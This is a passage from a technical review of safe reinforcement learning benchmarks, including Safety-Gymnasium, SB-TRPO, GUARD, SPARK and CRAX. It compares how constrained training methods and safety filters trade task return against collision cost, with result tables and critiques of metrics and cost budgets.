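CPPO-PID is PPO with the PID-Lagrangian weight, and RCPO is another Lagrangian method. PCPO and CUP project their updates back towards policies that meet the constraint. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget most often, but in the median task it kept only 13 percent of PPO's return. The three methods that kept 30 percent or more met the budget in about half of the tasks. None of the eight methods met the budget on the Button task with the Racecar robot.

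Some methods stayed within the cost budget while the robot hardly did the task. On level 2 of Goal with Doggo, PPO had a return of 42.04 at a cost of 123.3. All eight constrained methods were far below the budget, seven of them with a cost of zero, but none had a return above 0.28. Results were better on level 1, where CPO had the highest return of any constrained method, 12.73 at a cost of 12.4, although in 2019 it had gone well over budget with Doggo.

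The Velocity tasks were much easier. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98 percent lower than PPO's, and its return was 45 percent lower. A robot that is moving too fast can slow down and keep going, without having to find a route around a hazard.

Ji and colleagues also found that, during training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung further above and below the budget than CPO's, and that CPPO-PID's cost spent less time far above it than PPO-Lagrangian's. On the 15 collision tasks, the median return was 0.03 for CPPO-PID and 0.13 for PPO-Lagrangian, which does not fit their description of the two methods' returns as close.

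Safety-Gymnasium checks its SafePO code by comparing four of the algorithms with other people's versions in ten environments. One version of an algorithm could stay within the cost budget while another exceeded it. On level 1 of Goal with Point, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 1.50 times the budget in SafePO and 0.77 times the budget in OpenAI's code. On level 1 of Button with Car, both versions of FOCOPS exceeded the budget, with a cost of 1.21 times the budget in SafePO and 6.02 times in the original code, which also earned far more return. Differences of this size make it risky to compare a new method with scores copied from an earlier paper.

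SafePO scored higher than OpenAI's code on the summary measure, average return divided by average cost. For PPO-Lagrangian, the ratio was 0.64 with SafePO and 0.41 with OpenAI's code. But this measure rewards low cost even when the policy is already within budget. For example, a policy with a return of 0.1 and a cost of 0.1 gets a ratio of 1, while a policy with a return of 0.6 and a cost of 0.9 gets only 0.67, although both are within budget and the second earns six times the return.

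### One budget for every task

Researchers still use the suite in 2026, with budgets that vary from paper to paper. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) used it to test whether an algorithm can learn a constraint it isn't given. An annotator compares two episodes, picks the safer one, and labels each as safe or unsafe. The paper's method, PbCRL, fits a cost function to these answers, and a Lagrangian method then trains the policy against that function. In the robot experiments, the annotator was a program that read the simulator's cost, so the results measure how well PbCRL recovers the benchmark's rule, not whether people would agree with it.

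The standard way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that one episode is preferred. The model can rank episodes correctly and still underestimate their average cost. Li, Ruan and Geng argue that this matters because unsafe events come in clusters. A robot that has just hit something is likely to have more unsafe events soon afterward, so a few episodes have very high costs and raise the average. On Goal, with a budget of 20, a policy trained with the standard model ended at a cost of 26.97. PbCRL pushes the learned costs of unsafe episodes further above the threshold, and its policy ended at 18.50 with almost the same return.

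For their main results they set the budget at 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button, because they consider the later tasks harder. They then repeated the experiment with a budget of 20 everywhere. PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true cost, did as follows with the Point robot:

| Task | Budget | Return | Episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 36.17 |
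| Push | 20 | 1.81 | 19.82 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| Button | 20 | 2.62 | 18.50 |

At a budget of 20, the four methods still differed in cost on Push and Button. On Push, the policy trained with the standard Bradley–Terry model had a cost of 28.21, well over the budget, while PbCRL's had 20.66. The returns were similar, ranging on Push only from 0.73 to 1.90. Li, Ruan and Geng describe the returns on both tasks as near zero and conclude that the methods became indistinguishable, but PPO-Lagrangian still kept 38 percent of its earlier return on Push and 29 percent on Button.

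Adjusting the budget to each task makes sense for comparing algorithms, because a budget that is too loose has no effect on training and one that is too tight leaves every robot close to idle. But "within budget" then no longer means the same level of safety in each task. PPO-Lagrangian passes on Button with a cost of 38.25 but narrowly fails on Goal with 20.70. The acceptable number of unsafe steps depends on what the robot might hit and how badly, not on how hard the task is to learn.

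One solution is to report each method at several budgets. The two rows for Push show that lowering the permitted cost from 35 to 20 reduces the return by more than half. The SB-TRPO tests use the strictest budget, allowing no cost at all on the same tasks.

### A budget of 10 and a method that reuses old data

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) sets a budget of 10 on five collision tasks. Its episodes last 400 steps instead of 1,000, and each step covers 2.5 times as much simulated time. A budget of 10 over 400 steps therefore allows the robot to be unsafe in 2.5 percent of steps, the same share as a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, and to spend about the same simulated time inside a hazard. Brief touches count for more, because a touch scored as one unit uses up a tenth of the budget instead of a twenty-fifth.

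COX-Q is an off-policy method, which means it keeps learning from data that earlier policies gathered. Such methods need fewer simulator steps, but they have two safety weaknesses. They often underestimate future cost, and the robot explores with a different policy from the one it is learning, so training can be more dangerous than running the finished policy.

COX-Q limits how far exploration can stray. It first converts the episode budget into a limit on estimated discounted cost:

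d = episode budget × (1 − γᵀ) / (T × (1 − γ))

With a budget of 10, T = 400 steps and γ = 0.975, d is about 1.0. The robot then shifts its planned action in a direction that promises more reward. If the shift would raise the cost, its size may be at most

(d − estimated cost) / (rise in cost per unit of shift)

If the cost limit is 1, the estimated cost is 0.6 and each unit of shift adds 0.2, the robot can shift by up to 2 units. If the estimate is above the limit, COX-Q searches for a direction that raises reward and lowers cost.

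The five tasks were level 2 of Goal with Point, level 2 of Button with Point, both levels of Button with Car, and level 1 of Push with Point. Over ten seeds, COX-Q matched or beat the other off-policy methods' returns, with the clearest gains on Push and on Button with Car. Its cost exceeded the budget early on but settled below it in both training and tests. The on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh data, stayed within the constraint but had much lower returns.

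The limit on exploration doesn't seem to explain the gains, because the results on these tasks hardly changed when Li, Kooij and Spaan removed it. Reward and cost pulled the action in conflicting directions in fewer than 10 percent of the first 200,000 steps. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is the estimate of future cost, which is too low early in training because unsafe events are rare in the data.

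The same paper counts collisions directly in SMARTS, a driving simulator where a crash ends the episode. After one training run per method, each car drove 2,000 test episodes in each of three traffic scenarios. At an intersection, COX-Q crashed in 12 episodes and CAL, an earlier off-policy method, in 23. During training, however, COX-Q had 1,123 unsafe events there, compared with 739 for CAL. COX-Q also had fewer test crashes but more unsafe training events than CAL in the other two scenarios.

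A car could also have a low collision count because it failed to finish. In the overtaking scenario, COX-Q crashed 99 times and never ran out of time. A variant with a different exploration rule crashed 97 times but ran out of time in 887 episodes.

Li, Kooij and Spaan gave crashes and driving off the road the same cost, 10. They had first tried giving some unsafe events higher costs than others, but the car tended to drive off the road, which had a lower cost, instead of learning to avoid the collision.

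## SB-TRPO: the same tasks with no cost allowed

The robot experiments so far used budgets from 10 to 40, all of which let a robot be unsafe for part of an episode. A robot that spends 20 steps inside a hazard in every episode stays within a budget of 25 but never completes a safe episode. In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) accept such budgets for gradual costs such as wear or battery use. They object to these budgets where any violation would be catastrophic, as when a robot works near people, and they set the budget to 0.

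A budget of 0 limits how many episodes can be unsafe, which a budget of 25 does not. If each unsafe step costs 1 and no step has a negative cost, every unsafe episode costs at least 1, so

share of unsafe episodes ≤ average episodic cost

An average cost of 0.01 therefore means that at most 1 percent of episodes are unsafe, and an average of 0 leaves essentially none. With an average of 25 the inequality says nothing, since a share can't exceed 1 anyway. (All this concerns the true average. A run of test episodes without any cost doesn't prove that the true average is 0.)

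Kanwar and colleagues also argue that using a positive budget confuses a safety requirement with a training setting. For learning to progress, a robot has to incur a cost of about 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Push with Point, and well below 1 on Circle and the speed-limit tasks. This cost also varies with the algorithm and the network.

### Dividing each update between cost and return

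Standard methods work poorly with a budget of zero. Cost can never be below 0, so the penalty weight in a Lagrangian method can rise but never fall. When CPO is over budget, which is now most of the time, it takes steps that only reduce cost. Kanwar and colleagues describe how this drives the robot into places such as a corner without hazards. To get out and do the task, the robot would have to incur some cost for a while, which CPO does not allow.

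SB-TRPO, short for Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, asks for less cost reduction at each update and uses the slack to raise return:

1. The program runs the current policy for 20,000 steps and estimates how small changes to the network would affect return and cost.
2. It works out two candidate changes, both within TRPO's limit on how far a policy may move in one update. One raises return as much as possible and the other lowers cost as much as possible.
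3. It requires the update to achieve at least a fraction β of the best available cost reduction. In the main experiments β is 0.75.
4. It mixes the two candidates and gives the cost-reducing one the smallest weight, μ, that meets this requirement.
5. It shrinks the mixture, if necessary, until the new policy is within the limit and its estimated cost is no higher than before.

The weight comes from a short formula. Let u be the amount by which the return-raising change would increase cost, and w the amount by which the cost-reducing change would lower it. Then

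μ = (u + βw) / (u + w)

For example, if u = 2, w = 4 and β = 0.75, the update has to lower cost by 3. The formula gives μ = 5/6, and the mixture changes cost by 2 × 1/6 − 4 × 5/6 = −3. If the return-raising change alone lowers cost by 3 or more, μ is 0 and the whole update goes towards return.

With β = 1, every update lowers cost as much as possible, as CPO does when it is over budget. A higher β should therefore make the robot safer but less productive. Kanwar and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, but their results fit the definition. In one variant of the method, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 on Goal with Car increased the share of safe episodes from 40 to 62 percent and lowered return.

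The SB-TRPO paper proves that a small enough update lowers cost whenever the estimates show a way to do so. Such an update also keeps return from falling if the cost-reducing change doesn't conflict with improving return. Both results assume exact estimates, which a real training run never has.

### Safe reward and safety probability

Average cost doesn't show how many episodes were entirely safe, so Kanwar and colleagues add two measures. *Safety probability* is the share of episodes with a cost of zero. Entering a hazard also adds cost, so this is not quite a collision-free rate. *Safe reward* is the average return of the zero-cost episodes.

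In an invented example of ten episodes, six have no cost, and their returns are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The other four have returns of 5, 6, 8 and 9 and costs of 5, 10, 25 and 60.

safety probability = 6 / 10 = 0.6

safe reward = (0 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 6 = 2.0

The ordinary average return is 4.0, twice the safe reward, because this robot collects the most reward when it cuts through hazards. Its average cost is 10, so it would stay within a budget of 25 even though four of its ten episodes were unsafe.

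The paper's appendix defines safe reward differently, as an average over all episodes with each unsafe one counted as zero, which gives 12 / 10 = 1.2 in the example. The main results use the earlier definition, and some appendix tables use this one. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian's safe reward on Push with Point is −0.63 in the main results and −0.49 in the appendix, which is −0.63 multiplied by its safety probability of 0.78.

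A third number combines the two measures with cost:

combined score = safety probability × safe reward / (average cost + 1)

The ten episodes score 0.6 × 2.0 / 11 = 0.11.

### Results on the navigation tasks

The comparison covers six navigation tasks at level 2, the most crowded level, and two speed-limit tasks. The Point robot is tested on Push, Goal and Button, and the Car robot on Push, Goal and Circle. In the other two tasks, the one-legged Hopper and the snake-like Swimmer have to move forwards under a speed limit. Kanwar and colleagues trained SB-TRPO and 11 baselines for 20 million steps with five seeds each. They kept SafePO's default settings for the baselines, apart from setting the budget to 0, but tuned SB-TRPO with a light search over β.

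Two of the baselines are recent variants of methods described earlier. C-TRPO resembles CPO but changes how it measures the distance between policies, so that only safe ones count as near. C3PO resembles P3O, with a capped penalty. Each cell below gives average return, then average cost, over the last 50 training episodes:

| Method | Point, Push | Point, Goal | Point, Button | Car, Push | Car, Goal | Car, Circle |
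|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.53 / 9.2 | 1.5 / 16 | 1.9 / 15 | 0.55 / 16 | 1.1 / 16 | 7.8 / 0.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.47 / 27 | 2.8 / 42 | 3.2 / 76 | −0.20 / 34 | 2.6 / 54 | 8.7 / 22 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −0.65 / 9.3 | 0.11 / 17 | −0.72 / 15 | −0.21 / 6.3 | 0.29 / 16 | 13 / 18 |
| CPO | −1.6 / 5.8 | −1.5 / 9.3 | −3.2 / 5.8 | −1.4 / 4.2 | −0.89 / 13 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| CUP | 0.18 / 25 | 7.2 / 110 | 5.2 / 120 | −0.03 / 85 | 6.1 / 110 | 9.6 / 48 |
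| CPPO-PID | −3.4 / 13 | −2.3 / 17 | −1.8 / 24 | −0.99 / 34 | −0.79 / 23 | 1.3 / 27 |
| FOCOPS | −0.29 / 35 | 6.5 / 88 | 9.9 / 88 | 0.07 / 35 | 6.0 / 86 | 8.4 / 3.9 |
| RCPO | −0.57 / 6.3 | 0.00 / 12 | −0.72 / 15 | −0.60 / 19 | 0.29 / 16 | 11 / 13 |
| PCPO | −1.4 / 14 | −1.6 / 18 | −2.2 / 8.8 | −0.58 / 17 | −0.95 / 17 | 12 / 4.4 |
| P3O | 0.30 / 15 | 0.05 / 36 | −0.01 / 23 | 0.38 / 28 | 0.73 / 40 | 7.6 / 11 |
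| C-TRPO | −1.7 / 7.8 | −2.5 / 8.7 | −2.3 / 6.0 | −1.3 / 8.9 | −2.1 / 8.5 | 0.56 / 3.9 |
| C3PO | −0.18 / 6.3 | −0.06 / 7.3 | −0.39 / 7.8 | 0.08 / 12 | −0.28 / 12 | 5.1 / 0.53 |

No method came close to zero cost on the five tasks with obstacles. The lowest average cost was CPO's 4.2 on Push with Car, where its return was negative. Return can be negative on these tasks because a robot loses reward when it moves away from its goal.

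Many of the policies were nevertheless safe in most of their episodes. The safety probabilities of SB-TRPO and seven of the baselines, as percentages, were:

| Method | Point, Push | Point, Goal | Point, Button | Car, Push | Car, Goal | Car, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 73 | 72 | 47 | 71 | 74 | 99 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 59 | 47 | 18 | 65 | 45 | 86 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 78 | 79 | 62 | 89 | 75 | 81 |
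| CPO | 77 | 86 | 76 | 93 | 82 | 99 |
| CUP | 67 | 15 | 3 | 47 | 15 | 75 |
| CPPO-PID | 77 | 78 | 61 | 69 | 73 | 89 |
| FOCOPS | 67 | 17 | 11 | 67 | 7 | 92 |
| RCPO | 75 | 80 | 64 | 78 | 75 | 86 |

Without Circle, which has a boundary but no obstacles, these eight methods and the five remaining tasks make 40 combinations. In 29 of them, more than half of the episodes were safe, but only nine of those 29, including four from SB-TRPO, had an average return above zero.

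SB-TRPO also gave up return for safety. On both Goal tasks and on Button, its return was about four fifths lower than that of the method with the highest return, which was safe in at most 15 percent of episodes. On Push, SB-TRPO had the highest return, though it was only about 0.5. PPO's 2019 reference return with Point on the easier level 1 of Goal was 25.2, so an SB-TRPO return of 1.5 on level 2 is low.

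SB-TRPO would meet the usual budget of 25 on all of these tasks. Yet on Goal with Point, 28 percent of its episodes were unsafe, and since the average cost over all episodes was 16, the unsafe ones averaged about 57. Average cost and safety probability can also rank methods differently. On Push with Point, CPPO-PID had a higher average cost than SB-TRPO but a slightly larger share of safe episodes, although the difference is well within the variation between seeds.

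The tasks without obstacles were easier. SB-TRPO was safe in 99 percent of episodes on Circle and with Hopper, and in 98 percent with Swimmer. Kanwar and colleagues claim that every method with a lower cost also had a lower return, but their Swimmer results contradict this. With Swimmer, P3O had a return of 110 and a cost of 0.22, while SB-TRPO had a return of 49 and a cost of 0.87.

The obstacle tasks use only Point and Car, the two simplest robots in the suite. Hopper and Swimmer have joints, but their cost depends only on speed. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method could keep a leg or an arm from hitting something.

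### Relaxing the budget to 15

Kanwar and colleagues also retrained four baselines with a budget of 15 on four of the tasks. On Goal with Point, this made C-TRPO almost as good as SB-TRPO. C-TRPO's safe reward, averaged over all episodes, rose from −2.2 to 1.2, and its safety probability fell from 0.88 to 0.66. SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.6 and a safety probability of 0.68.

With Swimmer, the same budget was far too loose. C-TRPO's safety probability fell from 0.97 to 0.01, and the other three baselines had almost no safe episodes either. This supports the argument that a positive budget must be adjusted for each task. SB-TRPO also has a setting, β, but one value worked for all eight tasks.

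### Filters that stop the robot

Another way to reach zero violations is to correct the robot's actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests this on Safety-Gymnasium tasks where the Car robot must not cross a square wall or hit a pillar. A filter replaces any action it predicts would be unsafe with one from a learned fallback policy. One version of the filter uses a network's estimate of whether the current state is safe. The other monitors simulated runs instead and had zero violations.

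The proof behind that result depends on Car being safe once it has stopped, which is true among fixed pillars and walls. Stopping would not be enough on the Button task, where a moving gremlin can run into a stationary robot. A walking robot also can't always stop without falling over.

A filter based on learned estimates has weaker support. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) tests one on level 2 of Goal with Car, a task also used to test SB-TRPO. The filter switches to a safe policy when a predicted safety value drops below a threshold, which it adjusts as the robot moves. It had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.01, which had fewer than the task policy alone.

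### Does a zero budget reward inaction?

A robot that never moves on the Goal task has a safety probability of 1, higher than that of any trained policy in the comparison. Its safe reward and combined score are both 0. On Goal with Point, a combined score of 0 would still beat the six of the 11 baselines that had negative scores.

*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of video-game tasks that the policy sees through a camera, reports the same difficulty. In one setting, a violation can end the episode and forfeit all of the episode's reward. Two versions of PPO that took cost into account became so cautious that they earned almost no reward. The paper suggests starting with a positive cost budget and gradually reducing it to zero during training.

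Kanwar and colleagues attribute the robots' inaction to the training methods rather than the zero budget. While CPO is reducing cost, its updates don't take return into account. SB-TRPO tries to increase return in every update, and its average return was positive on all eight tasks. The videos of Car on Goal fit this explanation, since robots trained with CPO and C-TRPO stayed away from the area with the objects, while the one trained with SB-TRPO drove slowly around them.

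These results show that a method can aim for zero cost without giving up on the task, but not that it can reach zero cost and still do the task, at least among obstacles. SB-TRPO also rejects any update that raises the estimated cost, so a robot that had already retreated to a safe corner might be as hard to draw out as it would be under CPO.

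## GUARD: constrained training and action correction on the same robots

Kanwar and colleagues compared SB-TRPO only with other methods that change how the policy learns. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested both these methods and ones that correct the policy's actions on the same tasks, using robots that include arms, legged bodies and a drone. GUARD extends Safety Gym's code.

Every method in the comparison is built on TRPO and uses the same network size, so differences in score should come mainly from the part that handles safety. Five methods train the policy to keep its cost down: CPO, PCPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-FAC and TRPO-IPO. TRPO-FAC is a Lagrangian method that uses a network to set a separate penalty weight for each state. TRPO-IPO adds to the training objective a barrier term that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget.

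Two methods correct actions. TRPO-SL adds the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, which swaps an action for the nearest one it predicts to be safe. TRPO-USL estimates how much cost an action will eventually lead to, then shifts the action in 20 small steps that each lower the estimate.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

The experiments use nine robots:

| Robot | Body | Actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Point | The simple robot from Safety Gym | 2 |
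| Swimmer | Three links in a chain | 2 |
| Arm3 | Arm on a fixed base | 3 |
| Drone | Four propellers | 4 |
| Hopper | One leg | 5 or 6 |
| Arm6 | Arm on a fixed base | 6 |
| Humanoid | Two legs, with arms that don't move | 6 or 8 |
| Ant | Four legs | 8 |
| Walker | Two legs | 10 |

The lower figure for Hopper and Humanoid is in the paper's text, and the higher one is in its tables of actions. Walker is easier to control than you would expect from its ten actuators, because the simulator holds its torso at a fixed height.

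There are four tasks:

- In Goal, the robot has to reach a series of positions, on the floor or in the air.
- In Push, it has to move a ball to a goal. The ball can roll away, which makes this harder than pushing Safety Gym's box.
- In Chase, it has to stay close to several targets that move away from it.
- In Defense, it has to keep moving targets out of a protected circle.

GUARD keeps Safety Gym's obstacles and adds floating hazards for robots that move in three dimensions. It also adds ghosts, which follow the robot. A designer can make a ghost solid or let the robot pass through it.

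| | Fixed | Moves when pushed | Moves by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No physical body | Hazard, 3D hazard | | Ghost, 3D ghost |
| Physical body | Pillar, button | Vase | Gremlin, solid ghost, solid 3D ghost |

(One table in the paper labels hazards as solid and pillars as passable, which contradicts its text.)

According to the equations of motion, a ghost slows down as it approaches the robot and stops at a set distance, so whether it can overrun a stationary robot depends on how that distance compares with the ghost's size.

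Zhao and colleagues report 45 tests. Thirty-six run each of the nine robots on each of the four tasks with eight hazards, and the other nine repeat the Goal task with eight ghosts. None includes a pillar or a vase, so even the arms are tested mostly on staying out of marked zones, not on avoiding solid objects.

### Three averages and a budget of zero

GUARD uses the same three measures as Safety Gym: average return, average episodic cost and cost rate. The results are averages over two seeds, taken at the end of training. Most robots trained for 6 million steps, while Ant and Walker trained for 30 million.

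The budget is 0. A budget of 25 would have had little effect on Goal with hazards, where unconstrained TRPO stayed below 25 with every robot. But TRPO-IPO's barrier uses the logarithm of the amount remaining in the budget, which is never positive when the budget is 0. The logarithm is then undefined, so the code must depart from the formula somehow, which may partly explain the method's poor results.

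The safety layer and TRPO-FAC are meant to enforce a state-wise constraint, which averages measure badly. In principle, a state-wise constraint and a constraint on the average are equivalent when the budget is zero, but almost no policy reached zero. Above zero, an average can hide rare episodes in which the robot drives straight through a hazard. Judging by averages under a positive budget can also be unfair to a state-wise method, because a policy that never enters a hazard gets no more credit than one that barely passes, and it has probably given up return to stay out.

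For Arm3 on Goal, whether the safety layer looks safer than TRPO-Lagrangian depends on which average a researcher picks. The safety layer had the lowest final cost of any method, 0.48 compared with 2.14 for TRPO-Lagrangian, but its cost rate over the whole of training was about twice as high, 0.0115 compared with 0.0057. Over 6 million steps, that comes to about 69,000 units of cost for the safety layer and 34,000 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

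The likely cause is the warm-up, the first third of training, when both action-correcting methods run plain TRPO to gather data about what is unsafe. TRPO's cost rate with Arm3 was 0.0293. If the warm-up had the same rate, it contributed about 0.0098 of the safety layer's 0.0115. The rate after the warm-up would then be about 0.0026, less than half of TRPO-Lagrangian's average. So most of the cost rate comes from the warm-up, which the final cost excludes. Collisions during the warm-up do no harm in a simulator, but a real arm trained this way would have them too.

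### Which methods kept cost low

The table gives return, then episodic cost, on Goal with eight hazards for six of the robots:

| Method | Point | Arm3 | Drone | Arm6 | Ant | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 26.2 / 7.5 | 19.9 / 23.9 | 19.6 / 1.7 | 4.4 / 15.0 | 59.4 / 8.0 | 56.7 / 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.5 / 2.5 | 6.1 / 2.1 | 17.5 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 6.9 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 33.8 / 3.4 |
| TRPO-FAC | 27.0 / 2.2 | 10.1 / 3.3 | 17.0 / 1.1 | 2.4 / 9.0 | 48.3 / 5.7 | 42.6 / 4.4 |
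| TRPO-IPO | 20.3 / 4.4 | 2.4 / 12.6 | 15.7 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 5.6 | 2.6 / 6.3 | 7.3 / 6.7 |
| CPO | 25.9 / 3.2 | 16.3 / 22.1 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 4.4 / 13.0 | 60.2 / 8.1 | 51.9 / 8.0 |
| PCPO | 24.9 / 3.7 | 21.5 / 16.3 | 5.0 / 0.2 | 1.2 / 13.9 | 60.4 / 8.9 | 55.0 / 10.0 |
| TRPO-SL | 19.1 / 3.5 | 4.2 / 0.5 | 11.0 / 0.2 | 2.1 / 14.2 | 24.1 / 46.0 | 40.0 / 12.7 |
| TRPO-USL | 24.7 / 7.0 | 15.7 / 8.7 | 17.4 / 1.1 | 2.6 / 9.4 | 59.2 / 9.2 | 57.1 / 9.9 |

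With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-FAC cut TRPO's cost by about two thirds or more and kept nearly all of its return, and CPO did almost as well. With Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian made a similar cut in cost but lost 41 percent of the return, while CPO kept all of the return but had a cost no lower than TRPO's. Ray and colleagues found a similar difference between Lagrangian methods and CPO with Doggo in 2019, though their Lagrangian policies barely moved.

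The safety layer's results depended most on the robot's body. With Arm3 it almost eliminated the cost, but with Ant the cost was nearly six times as high as with no protection. In the Goal tests with hazards, the layer raised the cost for all four legged robots and lowered it for the other five. It did the same in the tests with ghosts.

Zhao and colleagues blame the layer's linear prediction, which becomes inaccurate when a robot's movements are highly nonlinear. This is consistent with the difference between robots with and without legs, because the effect of a motor command on a leg depends on whether the foot is on the ground, so a prediction that holds at one step may be wrong at the next. But legs don't explain all the results. On Push, the layer more than doubled the cost for Arm6, which has no legs, and slightly lowered it for the legged Hopper and Humanoid.

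GUARD makes conflicting claims about action correction. It first describes the two action-correcting methods as better at reducing cost than CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods, but later ranks them last for safety. On Goal with hazards, the safety layer had the lowest cost with two of the nine robots, Arm3 and Drone. TRPO-USL, the other action-correcting method, had the lowest cost with none, and it behaved much like TRPO with Point, Ant and Walker. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest cost with three robots, TRPO-FAC with two, and CPO and TRPO-IPO with one each.

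Zhao and colleagues found no steady trend in return or cost as the number of actuators grew. TRPO-Lagrangian kept about 30 percent of TRPO's return with the two arms but about 60 percent with Ant and Walker, which have more actuators.

Only one of the 45 tests produced a final cost of zero to four decimal places. This was the safety layer with Drone on Defense, where it also had the lowest return of all eight methods.

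Ghosts were generally harder to avoid than hazards. On Goal with Arm6, TRPO's cost rose from 15.0 among hazards to 49.0 among ghosts. With Point it fell slightly, contrary to the paper's claim of an increase for every robot. Some of the differences are hard to attribute to the ghosts. With Arm3, for example, TRPO's return was 19.9 among hazards and 94.7 among ghosts on an otherwise identical task. The scores come from only two seeds and hand-tuned settings, so they are better read as a record of how the methods of 2023 behaved than as a current ranking.

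### SPARK: clearance for each part of a humanoid

GUARD's Humanoid can't move its arms, so we can learn little from it about a robot that walks up to a shelf and reaches into it. In *SPARK*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for that kind of movement around the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. Their model has seven joints in each arm, three in the waist and three ways to move the base, for a total of 20 degrees of freedom. It leaves out the mechanics of walking. Half of the tests fix the base, which leaves 17.

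The obstacles are 10 or 50 floating spheres, either fixed or drifting. SPARK also represents the robot's body by spheres, most of them 5 cm in radius, at the shoulders, elbows, wrists, hands and torso. Between two spheres, the clearance is

clearance = distance between centres − radius of one − radius of the other

and a negative value means that they overlap. The program checks 19 body spheres against every obstacle, which makes 950 distances when there are 50 obstacles. It also checks 29 pairs of body parts against each other, so an arm that hits the torso counts as a collision. It doesn't check the pelvis or legs, and a knee could pass through an obstacle without affecting the score.

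The safety score at each step depends on the depth of the overlap:

score = exp( −overlap² / 0.0002 )

With the overlap in metres, the score is 1 when nothing overlaps, 0.61 at 1 cm, 0.14 at 2 cm and 0.01 at 3 cm. Unlike Safety Gym's cost, it distinguishes a graze from a deeper collision, but all collisions deeper than about 3 cm score almost 0. SPARK then averages the score over the steps. A robot that overlaps an obstacle by 4.6 mm at every step scores 0.9, the same as one that is deep inside an obstacle for a tenth of the steps and clear of it for the rest.

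Sun and colleagues did not test any learned policies. A conventional controller proposes each movement, and one of five model-based methods corrects it. Three of these look for the command closest to the proposed one that meets a safety condition for every pair of spheres:

- The control barrier function (CBF) always limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, and the limit tightens as the gap closes.
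- The safe set algorithm (SSA) steps in only when the robot is too close, and then requires it to back away at a minimum rate.
- The sublevel safe set method (SSS) also waits until the robot is too close, but requires a faster retreat the further the robot is past the limit.

The other two methods are simpler. The potential field method (PFM) pushes the nearest point of the robot away from the obstacle, and the sliding mode algorithm (SMA) corrects only the worst violation. All five methods assume that the robot reaches any commanded speed instantly, which a heavy arm can't do. SPARK's software accepts learned policies, but the paper leaves them to future work.

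A separate measure, the success rate, is the share of trials in which the robot reaches its goal within 200 steps without a collision. With a fixed base and 50 fixed obstacles, the results were:

| Method | Safety score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0.86 | 70% |
| SSA | 0.68 | 87% |
| SSS | 0.67 | 90% |
| SMA | 0.59 | 95% |
| PFM | 0.36 | 42% |

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders, except for PFM, which came last on both. A robot that stays clear of obstacles but never reaches its goal has a high safety score and still counts as a failure, which may explain part of CBF's result.

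Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, a preprint without peer review, reran one SPARK task and counted the steps in which any clearance to an obstacle was negative. This is close to Safety Gym's rule of one unit per unsafe step. The counts were:

| Method | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
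| SMA | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| PFM | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Four methods tied at zero with 5 obstacles, CBF did best with 15, and SMA did best with 30. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the safest method depends on how crowded the scene is. But three of the five counts fell when the number of obstacles rose from 15 to 30, so the obstacles' positions may have mattered as much as their number.

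## CRAX: seven methods compared over many repeated runs

GUARD's scores come from two training runs per method and Safety Gym's from three, so some of the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance. Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX to speed up repeated runs by moving both the simulation and the training to a graphics card (GPU). They compared seven safe learning methods over ten runs each, then measured how much the results depend on the number of runs and on the training settings.

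### The tasks and the robots

CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and eight robot bodies. The main comparison pairs each task with one robot:

| Task | Robot tested | What adds cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Point | Entering a zone; touching a solid obstacle | 12 zones become 12 zones and 8 solid obstacles |
| Circle | Point | Leaving the permitted area; hazards inside it | The area shrinks and gains 2 hazards |
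| Push | Point | Entering a zone; touching a solid obstacle | The place to push the block to starts moving |
| Reach | Arm with two links | Any part of the arm crossing a flat hazard | 4 hazards become 10 |
| Pathway | Two-legged Walker | A foot inside a zone; a fall | The largest gap between zones shrinks from 6 m to 2 m |
| Velocity | Humanoid | Exceeding a speed limit | The limit falls from 1.41 to 0.71 m/s |
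| Height | Humanoid | Rising above a height limit | The limit falls from 1.30 m to 1.00 m |
| Lift | Six-legged Spider | A restricted foot touching the floor | 2 restricted feet become 4 |

Goal, Circle and Push also accept a four-legged robot, the Spider and the humanoid, but the reported results use only Point, which in CRAX is a sphere with two actuators. The humanoid has 17 actuators and 23 degrees of freedom, but its cost depends only on its speed or its height, so we can't tell from its scores whether it could avoid hitting a shelf with its arms.

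Reach comes closest to collision avoidance with a jointed body. The program checks points along both links of the arm, so the elbow can add cost as well as the tip. However, the arm moves only in a plane and has two actuators.

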